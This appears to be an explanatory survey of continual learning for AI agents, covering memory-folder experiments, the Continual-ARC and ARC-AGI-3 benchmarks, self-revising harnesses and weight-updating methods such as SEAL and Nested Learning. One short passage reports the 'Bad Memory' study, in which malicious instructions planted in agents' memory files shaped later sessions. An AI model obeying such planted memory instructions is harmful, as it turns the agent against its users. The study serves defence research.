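Continual-ARC tests whether an agent still has a skill the next time it needs it. An ARC puzzle has a hidden rule, such as "tile copies of the pattern", that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, and the solver has to infer the rule from examples. Lenton and colleagues at the company Unify chose these puzzles because they need no specialist knowledge. Each stream has 200 puzzles, with 25 rules that come up eight times each. The grid is new every time, so an agent can't reuse a saved answer.

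The agent can buy a worked example or submit an answer. Each example costs 1, each wrong answer costs 1, and failing the puzzle costs the full budget of 16. An agent that buys three examples, gets one answer wrong and then succeeds has used 4/16, or 25%. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it 100 new puzzles that use the 25 familiar rules and 100 that use unfamiliar ones. On each test they compute

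$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

where *U* is the average share of the budget that the agent used and *U*₀ is the share used by a copy whose state they wipe before every puzzle. If the copy uses 40% and the agent 30%, then *S* is 0.25. The result is zero if experience saved nothing and 1 if the agent needed no examples and made no mistakes. For the stream itself, they use a similar measure that doesn't expect the agent to save anything the first time it meets a rule.

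Most experiments used two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, in a harness called prime-agent. Two simple programs served as comparisons. One saved the examples the model had bought and showed them again for free. The other prompted the model to write Python code for each rule, checked the code against the examples and ran it when the rule came up again.

| Share of budget saved (*S*) | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, unfamiliar | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, unfamiliar |
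|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harness with its normal prompts | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Harness with expert instructions | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Saved examples | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Saved programs | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Weights trained during the stream | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

With its normal prompts, the harness saved less than the program that only replayed old examples, even though the model was told in its instructions that puzzles would return with new grids. GLM's 0.25 is an average over three runs.

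GLM failed mostly because of retrieval. It had written down a rule for every type of puzzle, but the harness showed it only six stored entries each time and chose them before the next puzzle was known. The right rule reached GLM on only 40 of 154 returns, or 26%, a result Lorica describes without naming the framework. That rate is far below 80%, the lowest chance in the earlier table on finding stored lessons.

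Other harnesses failed in other ways, and none of them saved the examples they had paid for. prime-agent kept a note for later sessions only if the model marked it "global", which the newer GPT-6 Luna never did. hermes-agent loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained only general advice. openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory.

Lenton and colleagues then asked the models to store anything that might help later. This clearly helped only in prime-agent, which saved 0.42 with GPT-6 Luna. More specific instructions, to write a program for each rule, test it, store it and reuse it, worked much better. With these, all three harnesses saved between 0.62 and 0.72 with GPT-6 Luna. So agents with fixed weights and existing tools can remember most of what they need for these puzzles. They lacked either the judgement to see what was worth storing or a prompt that brought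 this out. The specific instructions also gave the models a good deal of help, since they were written by an expert who already knew how to do well.

### Notes and weights with the same teacher

Training was the only method that clearly helped with unfamiliar rules. As Qwen worked through the stream, GLM generated its own move for each situation Qwen reached. Between puzzles, Lenton and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights so that Qwen imitated those moves. The untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles, and the trained version solved 47 to 52.

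Part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness. The untrained Qwen solved 31 puzzles in a plain loop that needed no tools, so the harness had been lowering its score. Expert instructions also raised its score in the harness, but only to between 22 and 33. The trained version beat both of these results, so it must have learned something about the puzzles as well.

The improvement was larger when two users shared one learner. Each user brought 25 different rules, so the model trained on 50, and the budget it saved on unfamiliar puzzles rose from 0.29 to 0.40. Lorica reports a success rate of about 62% for this version, up from about 18%. Increasing to four users and 100 rules brought no further improvement.

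Notes from the same teacher helped much less. GLM played the whole stream with the expert instructions, solved 98% of the puzzles and left its notes and programs for Qwen. When Qwen also had the instructions, it saved 0.34 on familiar rules but still nothing measurable on unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for deciding between written memory and weights. On these puzzles, a small model generalised only when its weights changed.

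That supports the case for changing weights, though less than it may seem to. Qwen was learning from a stronger model that had read the expert instructions, and the strongest models have no such teacher. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and a method in which the model teaches itself, and neither worked. The results also don't show that text can't carry general lessons. The stream comes from a collection of 400 rules, all of them combinations of 160 basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling a set of cells. An agent that saved those operations separately could reuse them on an unfamiliar puzzle, but these agents saved whole programs or general advice. A stronger model might make better choices about what to save. GLM benefited greatly from the same instructions that didn't help Qwen when Qwen wrote its own notes.

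### Short streams and long jobs

Continual-ARC also makes remembering easier than it would be in real work. Every puzzle has a label that identifies its rule, so the agent always knows which note it needs. A build error has no such label, and the same error message can have several causes. Lenton and colleagues included the labels deliberately, because recognising a familiar kind of problem is a separate skill.

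Other recent benchmarks cover more ordinary work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 sequences from 89 professional roles, with human-written grading criteria, but each sequence has only five levels. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether agents carry anything over from one machine-learning research project to the next.

*SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of tasks, and every memory system it tested beat the same harness without memory. This result is more favourable than Continual-ARC's, perhaps because the useful lessons were procedures that models can already write down. But adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

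Keeping state can also make agents less reliable. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found this when agents' sessions weren't reset between tasks. Reinforcement learning on sequences of tasks instead of single tasks made the agents more reliable. If that result holds up, part of the problem comes from training agents on isolated tasks, and developers can change that training without a new method.

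All these benchmarks can show that experience caused a gain, because they compare an agent with itself on the same problems. Each uses a sequence of five to a few hundred problems, designed so that earlier work helps with later ones, and a program or a written standard can score the results. In a real job, an agent may work for months without knowing which of its lessons will matter, and often without learning whether it did well.

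Longer sequences could change the ranking. Keeping everything in context works well for 40 database questions, but fails once the history no longer fits. Asawa expects to add longer sequences, and leaves open whether plain context would still do best over hundreds or thousands of instances. Short tests may also understate the benefit of maintenance. In the MemCon experiment, maintenance began to help only after the first 100 tasks, and five of the six tasks in Continual Learning Bench have fewer than 100 instances.

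## Experiments with prompts and harnesses while the weights stay fixed

On Continual-ARC, a set of expert instructions improved agents' memory more than the choice of harness did. The instructions changed only the text the model read. Researchers have tried to improve agents this way since 2023, by giving a fixed model better instructions, better files, and, more recently, time between sessions to check what it has written.

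### From written reflections to a playbook

Reflexion (2023), in which an agent stores explanations of its own failures, was among the simplest designs. Voyager, from the same year, had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing short programs, such as one to craft a pickaxe, and stored each working program with a description. Later programs could call earlier ones, so the agent didn't have to solve the easy parts of a hard task again.

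MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues at UC Berkeley also published in 2023, addressed the limited context window. As *Research Papers & Technical White Papers on Agent Memory* explains, it treats the window like a computer's main memory and external storage like its disk, and the model itself moves data between them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes ACE, one of the methods in the benchmark results above, in which a model keeps a playbook of separate entries. The model attempts tasks and turns what it learns into small additions or corrections to the playbook. The edits stay small because a model that keeps rewriting its whole playbook tends to shorten it and lose details.

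These designs mostly prescribe when the model reflects and what form the result takes. ACE's weak results on Continual Learning Bench suggest that such structure does little to guarantee good performance. The designs also do not show how well a model would do if it made those choices itself.

### A folder and very few instructions

Anthropic tested this in *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026. One experiment used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese-language account of the study, Claude starts each question in a new session, and only a folder of files carries over between sessions. After answering, Claude learns the correct answer and may write notes for later questions.

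IT之家, a Chinese technology site, gives the average rewards for the two newest models, and Park's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* adds those for Opus 5. The last column shows the gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain, assuming a maximum reward of 1.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Gain as share of room |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 60% |
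| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

These are large gains for a folder of text files. If Anthropic kept the benchmark's scoring, in which each query lowers the score by a fifteenth of a point, Opus 5.5's rise equals the gain from answering every question correctly with about two and a half queries instead of five.

The newest models didn't gain more than Opus 5, though. All three reached roughly the same reward with memory, and Opus 5.5 gained less because it started from a higher baseline. There may be little room for further gains, since even an agent that needs only one query per question earns 0.93.

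In the benchmark's original results, Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code averaged 0.21 on this task when its state was wiped and 0.55 when it was kept. Opus 5.5 therefore does better without any experience of the database than Sonnet 4.6 did with that experience. The comparison is loose because the harnesses differ, but over these model generations, upgrading the model improved the score more than keeping state did.

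### From failure to rule

The task allows an agent to learn in four steps. It records a wrong answer, forms a hypothesis about the cause, tests it, and writes down the result as a rule. Suppose the agent reports that a pair of headphones costs $8,999 and learns that the right answer is $89.99. It might guess that the database stores electronics prices in cents. It could test this by querying the prices of a few other electronic products and a few pieces of furniture. The resulting rule would be to divide electronics prices by 100 and leave other prices unchanged.

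Older Claude models stopped partway through this loop. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 got as far as forming hypotheses and filled its folder with scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed when the grader accepted them and wrote corrections when it didn't. Opus 5 was the first to complete the loop, and most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also completed the loop.

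An untested guess in a notes file is dangerous because the agent won't remember in the next session how it arrived at the guess. If the note is only "prices are in cents", the agent will divide the furniture prices by 100 as well. Recording the evidence next to the rule lets the agent judge later how much to trust the rule.

However, an agent can gain from memory without completing the loop. Opus 4.7 also improved clearly with memory, although its notes were less thorough. The task makes the loop unusually easy to complete, because the agent receives the right answer after every question. An agent that forecasts sales or edits a podcast may wait months for such feedback or never get it.

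### Good and bad instructions

In these runs, Anthropic told the models little more than that they had a memory folder. It then added specific rules one at a time and measured how each changed the gain from memory. When told to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of that gain.

Anthropic's explanation is that a strong model judges what matters better than a fixed rule can. Another, more specific reason is probably that a successful query confirms table names, units and ways of joining tables, which an agent can reuse on the next question but loses if it records only failures.

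Sonnet 4.6 needed more direction. It often didn't open its files, and it didn't test its guesses about why an answer was wrong. When Anthropic added a prompt telling it to read the notes before answering and to test hypotheses explicitly, its score nearly doubled. Lorica reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641, which is presumably the same result. The higher score is almost exactly what Sonnet 5.5 gets with no memory.

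The prompt can't have given Sonnet 4.6 any new ability, so the model must already have been able to use notes much better than it usually did, but it lacked the habit. Without the prompt, Sonnet 5 reads its notes first about nine times in ten, whereas Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time.

Anthropic currently gives its leading models simple guidance. They should write a note when someone asks them to remember something or when something is clearly worth keeping, and decide the rest themselves. This seems to conflict with Continual-ARC, where detailed instructions worked much better than general encouragement. But a strong model's judgement can be better than a poor rule, such as "record only failures", and still worse than the Continual-ARC instructions, which came from an expert who knew what would work. Anthropic also tested its own models in its own harness, which may suit them better.

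### Pokémon and the 413 files

Another experiment used the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which the player explores a map, catches creatures and wins badges by beating gym leaders. The game takes many thousands of steps, far more than fit in a context window. Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and Fable 5, from June 2026, each a folder to read and write, and compared them after about 10,000 steps.

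| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of notes | almost 1,000,000 | about 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 wrote down nearly everything, often with a separate file for each battle, item and character, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026). The game kept changing, so the notes went out of date and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game.

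Fable 5 recorded only information that the game would not show again. It saved plans and tested strategies, which would otherwise be lost, but not its money or map position, which were on the screen every turn. One file at the top of the folder held current goals, plans for gym battles and the model's own rules for using its memory. The other nine files covered routes and game mechanics.

One of those mechanics notes contains a "tested" rule that rests on a single success. Fable 5 had failed seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, then changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It wrote that it should change the timing after three or more failures, and that this had worked immediately. But catching a Magikarp depends partly on chance, so one success after seven failures is little evidence that timing mattered. This rule does almost no harm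 if it is wrong, but a similar rule about a build system could waste a lot of time.

The comparison also has limits. As Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, it consists of one game per model, described by the models' developer. Fable 5 is also much better than Sonnet 3.7 at nearly everything else, including reading a screen and planning a route, and would probably have won more badges even without notes, so the number of badges can't measure what the notes contributed. The contents of the folders are better evidence, because they show directly that the newer model chose more sensibly what to save. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes, revised it as it played, and finished the game.

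### Correcting a false note offline

Even a model with good judgement can save a mistaken note, and it may trust that note completely in a later session. Offline review gives the model a chance to find such notes. In the version that The Decoder describes, a background job reads the existing memory and, optionally, the records of up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new, organised memory without duplicates or outdated entries, and leaves the original intact. The idea builds on what researchers at the company Letta and UC Berkeley call sleep-time compute, in which a model uses the idle time between interactions to reorganise material it may need later.

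Anthropic's example comes from a part of *Pokémon Red* where the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who steps off a ledge near the entrance drops back to the road that led there and can't climb up again. Claude used a building called the Pokémon Center as a landmark. It stands by the western entrance, but Claude had noted that it was on the eastern side.

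When Claude walked out of the building, it concluded that it had already passed Mt. Moon and recorded the mountain as finished. A few steps later it fell off a ledge that its navigation tool didn't show, and it decided it had fallen because it had gone too far west. The false note remained because Claude used it to interpret new evidence. Claude fell off the same ledge three times, wrote that it should stop instead of going in circles, received an automatic message to continue, and walked back to the previous city. It never reached Cerulean City, on the other side of the mountain.

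Anthropic then ran an offline review on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the session transcript, then found and corrected the mistake. With the new note, it went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps, Qubit reports.

The review could check Claude's notes only because Claude had also kept the raw record. Without that record, the review might have made the false location more prominent by linking other notes to it. This is a good reason to keep full transcripts even when an agent rarely reads them.

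The experiment shows that a review can repair a note that has kept an agent stuck. Anthropic reports only this one case, so it doesn't show how often reviews find such errors or introduce new ones. The review could also detect this error from old transcripts, which can't reveal changes in the world after the last session. Trusting the newest entry isn't enough either. In the test of changed facts that Bronsdon reports, letting the latest note overwrite earlier ones did exactly as badly as never deleting anything.

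Some false notes are planted deliberately. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes a July 2026 study, *Bad Memory*, which examined Claude Code and Codex with four models. Malicious instructions placed in the agents' memory files affected later sessions, but attackers found it hard to make the agents write such instructions themselves.

A review also uses computing time, so an agent can't recheck everything every night. Qubit reports that Anthropic recommends checking notes more often if they go out of date quickly or if the model uses them a lot. The short text that the harness loads at the start of every session needs particular care, because an error there enters every later task. It also has to stay short, because models follow long instruction files less reliably, according to Claude Code's documentation as reported by 机器之心. Much of a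 review therefore consists of moving details out of this text and leaving links to them.

### When a wiki helps

Offline review can also produce new documents from old material. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it bought in May. The files contain about 420 million tokens, or 420 times what fits in a million-token context window. Agents running Opus 5 explored them over 128 sessions, each continuing from the last, and wrote a wiki of linked pages. They added pages, merged duplicates, and checked claims against the original files.

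Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions about the company by the share of grading criteria they met.

| What the model could use | Criteria met |
|---|---:|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki after 2 sessions | 54% |
| Search and wiki after 128 sessions | 61% |

When the model had only the wiki, each of the six doublings from 2 to 128 review sessions added about six percentage points on average. After 128 sessions, the model still did slightly worse with the wiki alone than with an ordinary search tool. The wiki was most useful as a guide for search, where it added eight points, though with only 25 questions, a difference of that size could partly be luck.

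The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. Assuming each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, that saving would offset the tokens used to build the wiki after 6,400 questions. A company might well ask that many in a year. For a company that asks only 25, building the wiki would use far more tokens than it saves, so the only benefit would be better answers.

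Tests on legal work show more clearly when a wiki is worth building. Anthropic asked Claude 24 questions about merger documents from Harvey LAB, a benchmark for legal tasks. More than half required information from several documents, and many also required judgement or arithmetic. Claude met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, most of the points the graders looked for appeared in a single document, and the wiki brought no clear benefit, presumably because search could already find them. A third task had only ten documents, totalling 115 kilobytes. Claude's wiki about them had 68 pages, totalling 203 kilobytes, and restated the documents without abstracting anything.

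Rewriting the instructions also helped in a simulated company acquisition, where Claude had to write a brief on a set of contracts and several agents built the wiki together. The agents all wrote to one table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries, so the brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then had Claude reflect on the failures, rewrite the instructions for building the wiki and build it again. The new instructions gave each contract its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. Lorica reports that the next version captured all 57 facts.

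In this last experiment, the agent revised its note-taking procedure, which changed its harness as well as its memory. It had a scored result to learn from, though, and Anthropic apparently judged the new version on the same facts that the old one had missed. Only a test on new contracts would show whether the revised instructions are generally better.

### A harness that rewrites itself

Continual Harness extends self-revision to nearly everything around the model. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, divides the agent's editable state into four parts:

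$$z_t = (p_t, \mathcal{G}_t, \mathcal{K}_t, \mathcal{M}_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t)$$

Here *p_t* is the system prompt, which contains the current strategy and open hypotheses. 𝒢*_t* is a set of helper agents, 𝒦*_t* is a library of skills written as Python programs, and ℳ*_t* is a store of facts and possible rules. The second equation is the policy from the opening section, with *z_t* in place of the memory *m_t*.

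The model can edit its skills, memory and helpers while it works. A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record at regular intervals and after each level won or game lost, then rewrites all four parts without restarting the run. Each memory has a confidence score, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly. The score explicitly separates guesses from tested rules, which Sonnet 4.6 failed to do in its notes.

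The system started *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald* with no memories, ready-made tools or special knowledge of the games. It reached the early and middle stages about as efficiently as a harness built by hand for the purpose.

Karten's team then tested Continual Harness on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games. An agent gets no description of the rules or the goal and has to work them out by playing. The score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it takes compared with people. On the 25 public games, Continual Harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.54% and cost $774. The same model in Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.25% and cost $5,674.

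Continual Harness took 62% of its actions by running saved skills. Of Hermes's 18,717 tool calls, 86% ran code, but only 0.07%, about 13 calls, saved skills or memories. Hermes kept rewriting similar programs to search for solutions or read the game's grid, then discarded them. As with the agents on Continual-ARC, the model had tools for saving but hardly used them unless the harness pushed it to.

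Karten also reports that Continual Harness took 1.48 times as many actions as people on the levels it completed, while Hermes took 15.30 times as many. These figures overstate the difference, because the team ended a game once Continual Harness had used five times the human number of actions on a level but let Hermes continue for up to 10,000 actions. Hermes's average could therefore include levels it finished very slowly, and it did complete more levels, 70 to 64. The early stop can't explain Continual Harness's higher score, because stopping a game could only lower that score. But the team played each game only once and didn't test a version without the skills or the Refiner, so how much each part contributed is still uncertain.

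### How quickly ARC-AGI-3 fell

By June 2026 standards, 20.54% was a good result. At the end of that month, the best model on the benchmark's verified leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8, had scored only 1.5%. It didn't stay good for long. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects systems built by researchers and developers, lists these results on the public games:

| System | Date in 2026 | Score | Cost |
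|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw | 15 May | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| Continual Harness | 18 June | 20.5% | $774 |
| NOOA | 9 July | 85.1% | $332 |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100.0% | $2,986 |

Six weeks after Continual Harness, another system had a perfect score. Some of the rise may come from newer models, but the top three systems all require the agent to check its theory of the game before relying on it. Retrodict logs every frame, and a proposed rule has to reproduce the recorded history before the agent uses a move on it. In baseline1, the agent writes a Python simulation of the game, verifies it, and then plans inside it. Tycho also uses a simulation, and tries to prove it wrong before a helper uses it for planning. These harnesses make the agent test its hypotheses, which Opus 5 was the first Claude model to do reliably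 by itself.

The leaderboard also has an entry from May that carries continually learned weights from one game to the next, and it scored 63.1%. This isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that changing the weights wasn't necessary for a top score on these games.

A high score alone doesn't show that the agent did the learning. ARC Prize itself submitted a "Human Intelligence Harness" that scored 95.3% because people had built their own understanding into it. The other entries have to be general purpose, so their harnesses can't include the solution to each game. The games are also short compared with a job. An agent that works out a game's rules and uses them on later levels has learned something, but it doesn't have to find that lesson again among a year of other notes.

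### Testing a strategy on old records

Google's Dream-RSI (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) uses past experience to choose search strategies. It is meant for agents that search for solutions to hard problems through thousands of attempts, where the expensive part is running the agent. Shivam explains that the system records each search as a tree of choices and outcomes, then turns the records into a simulator. The system can try a new search strategy on the recorded trees, where each outcome is already known. It picks a strategy that does well there and uses it for the next round of real attempts.

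Suppose a coding agent has the records of 50 difficult build failures, including everything it tried and what happened. It could test the strategy "clear caches before reinstalling packages" by calculating from the records how much sooner it would have found the fix in that order. This takes seconds, while repeating the 50 debugging sessions might take days.

Google reports up to 162 times fewer calls to the searching agent than with one existing system, with results as good or better in several settings, though the typical saving may be much smaller. A record contains outcomes only for choices that somebody tried, so replay can't show what would happen if a strategy did something new. Replay can improve the order in which an agent tries things, but discovering new ones requires fresh attempts, which Dream-RSI gets by alternating between replay and real search.

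Here the agent carries forward a better strategy for deciding what to try next, which it has tested on evidence before using. Microsoft's procedural memory has a similar aim but a simpler method. It analyses an agent's past work for successful patterns and missing steps, then writes procedures for later use. Microsoft found an improvement of about 5% on two agent benchmarks, which is modest compared with the gains on the database task.

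### Better models or training that nobody can see

In Anthropic's experiments, newer models made better use of the same plain folder, at least up to Opus 5. One explanation is that they are more capable overall. A model that reasons better will better judge what information a later session will need, and it will check its guesses more often because it recognizes that they may be wrong. If that is the whole explanation, no new method is necessary, and memory will keep improving as models do until it reaches the limits of what notes can hold.

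The other explanation is that Anthropic trained its newer models to use memory. The company had good reason to include its own memory tool in later training, but outsiders can't tell whether it did, or how much of the gain came from that training.

Sonnet 5's habit of reading its notes first is the strongest hint that its memory habits came from reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 could use its notes well when a prompt told it to, so the improvement in Sonnet 5 wasn't mainly due to greater intelligence. The experiments on search and storage showed that reinforcement learning produces reliable habits of this kind in smaller models. GPT-6 Luna's failure to keep its notes between sessions in one Continual-ARC harness is a second hint, because it suggests that general ability doesn't guarantee good memory habits in every setting.

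Some evidence points to general ability rather than training. In the Tencent experiments, Opus 5 roughly matched a specially trained writer across four memory systems, so if Anthropic did train it to use memory, the skill wasn't tied to one company's folder and commands. Karten finds that Continual Harness works best with strong models, even though it contains many tools that developers probably didn't train them on. Both explanations are probably partly right, with training accounting for more of the habit of consulting notes and general ability for more of the judgement about what to put in them.

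The gain would count against the need for a new method even if it came from undisclosed reinforcement learning on tasks that reward good notes. That is an existing method, and AgeMem and Mem-α have already shown small public versions of it. The gain would support that need only if Anthropic's training included a technique that outsiders don't yet know about, and nothing in these results requires one.

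If general ability is enough to produce these gains, any developer who gives a strong model a folder should see similar ones. If the gains depend on special training, a strong model without it will rarely save its work even when it has all the tools to do so, like Hermes, which saved its work in 13 of 18,717 calls.

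## Experiments that change the weights after release

On the strongest reading of the question, an agent must keep learning after release by updating its weights. The main obstacle is that training on new material can damage what the model learned earlier.

### How new training destroys old knowledge

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many minutes a build takes. It has one weight for compiling the code and one for running the tests, and it adds the weights that apply. Both weights are 5, so it correctly predicts 10 minutes for a full build. Training it on a compile-only build that took 8 minutes raises the first weight to 8. The model now predicts that build correctly, but it predicts 13 minutes for a full build instead of 10.

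Weights of 8 and 2 would fit both cases. Training on the new case alone didn't find them because that case gave no reason to lower the second weight. In a language model, each weight contributes to many abilities, so the same problem occurs on a far larger scale. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in toy models over 35 years ago, according to Transformer. The brain seems to avoid it partly by storing new memories in the hippocampus, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes more slowly.

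IBM sorts the usual remedies into three groups. One of them, **replay**, mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data. The toy model reaches 8 and 2 when it trains on both builds together. Replay requires either the old examples or a model that can generate good substitutes.

**Regularisation** limits how far important weights can move. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. In simplified form, it looks for the weights that minimise

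$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here *L*_new is the error on the new material, θᵢ\* is the old value of weight *i*, *Fᵢ* measures how much the old tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy model, both weights matter equally to the old case. If *L*_new is the squared error and λ and both *Fᵢ* are 1, the first weight settles at 6.5 and the second stays at 5. The model then predicts 6.5 minutes for the new case and 11.5 for the old one. Each prediction is off by 1.5 minutes, so the penalty has split the error between the two cases without finding the solution that fits both.

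The remaining remedy is **added capacity**. The toy model could get a third weight, equal to 3, that switches on only for builds without tests. It would then predict 8 and 10 correctly. But each addition makes the model larger, and the model needs a reliable way to decide when to switch on each new part.

### A model that writes its own training data

Training a language model directly on a new text does little to help it answer questions about that text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on short passages from SQuAD, a reading test. They then asked it questions about each passage without the passage in front of it. Its accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 32.7% before this training.

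SEAL, a method from Zweiger and colleagues, has the model rewrite material before training on it. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which here is a list of the passage's implications. A program then trains a small set of added weights on that list. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, the program trains a separate copy of the model on each, and the copies answer questions without seeing the passage. The program keeps the self-edit whose copy answers best and trains the original model to write more like it. Zweiger and colleagues did two rounds of this.

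| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage, reinforcement learning added 7.3 points, but the wording of the prompt mattered more. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4% without reinforcement learning and 55.6% with it.

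Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on puzzles from ARC with a Llama model of only 1 billion parameters. Here, each self-edit specified training settings and ways of varying the examples, such as rotating the grids. Of 40 self-edits on eight new puzzles, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. The same model solved none of the puzzles from examples in its context window. But they had picked puzzles that the model could solve after training with the best hand-tuned settings, so this success rate is weak evidence of how well SEAL would do on puzzles in general.

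SEAL combines synthetic data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, all of which developers already used, and it doesn't change the model's architecture. If the strongest reading required only that weights change in response to new material, existing methods would be enough.

Current methods aren't yet enough for learning that lasts. When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on eight passages in turn, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. They had not rewarded the model for remembering, and they suggest penalising it for losses on earlier tasks. SEAL's reward also requires questions with known answers for every passage, which are rarely available in ordinary use. The model could perhaps write its own questions while it still has the passage. The team describes fully deployed self-adapting models as "still far off" in MIT EECS's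 *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

An ordinary language model has parts that work on two extreme timescales. Its attention layers respond to every new token but carry nothing over once the context is gone. Its feed-forward layers hold what it learned in training and don't change afterwards. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose adding speeds in between. In Hope, their prototype, a chain of blocks replaces each feed-forward layer, and each block ℓ updates its weights after every *C*_ℓ tokens:

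$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_{i} - \sum_{t=i-C_\ell}^{i} \eta_t \nabla L(\theta^{(\ell)}_t; x_t) \quad \text{if } C_\ell \text{ divides } i$$

At every other position *i*, the block's weights stay the same. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the error on token *x_t* grows fastest, and η*_t* sets the size of the step the block takes in the opposite direction. A fast block might update every 1,000 tokens and a slow one every 10,000. If an update erases something from the fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and some of that knowledge can return to the fast block. This update rule is a version of the third equation from the opening section, with a separate update schedule for each part of θ.

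Hope changes the architecture, but developers wouldn't have to train a model from scratch to use it. Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters by copying their feed-forward weights into the new blocks, then training on another 15 billion tokens.

Behrouz and colleagues also trained smaller versions from scratch. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 56.8% for its predecessor, Titans, and 53.4% for a standard transformer. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* calls the margin small. Removing the chain of blocks lowered Hope's score by only 0.8 points, so other parts of the design produced much of the improvement.

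The version without ordinary attention also has a drawback for agents that keep notes. It scored 41.9% on one test of extracting facts from documents, while the transformer scored 67.3%. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and finds details in long texts about as well as a transformer does.

To measure forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they hadn't seen in training. When a standard model learned both in sequence from its context, it lost nearly everything it had gained. Their Hope model kept more with each added level of memory, and with three extra levels it did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. The result is promising, but the sequence contained only two languages, and the test measured only the loss of newly learned languages, not of older abilities such as programming.

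Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, judged that Hope hadn't solved forgetting. Its developers partly agree, writing in a follow-up paper that Hope can postpone forgetting but still has to fit new knowledge into the same capacity.

### Google's sleep framework

That follow-up is *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), which Google Research publicised that October in *The sleep framework*. Its method has the model alternate between a wake phase, in which it takes in new material, and a sleep phase, in which it takes in none and moves recent knowledge into weights that change more slowly. Anthropic's "dreaming" has a similar name but only reorganises text files.

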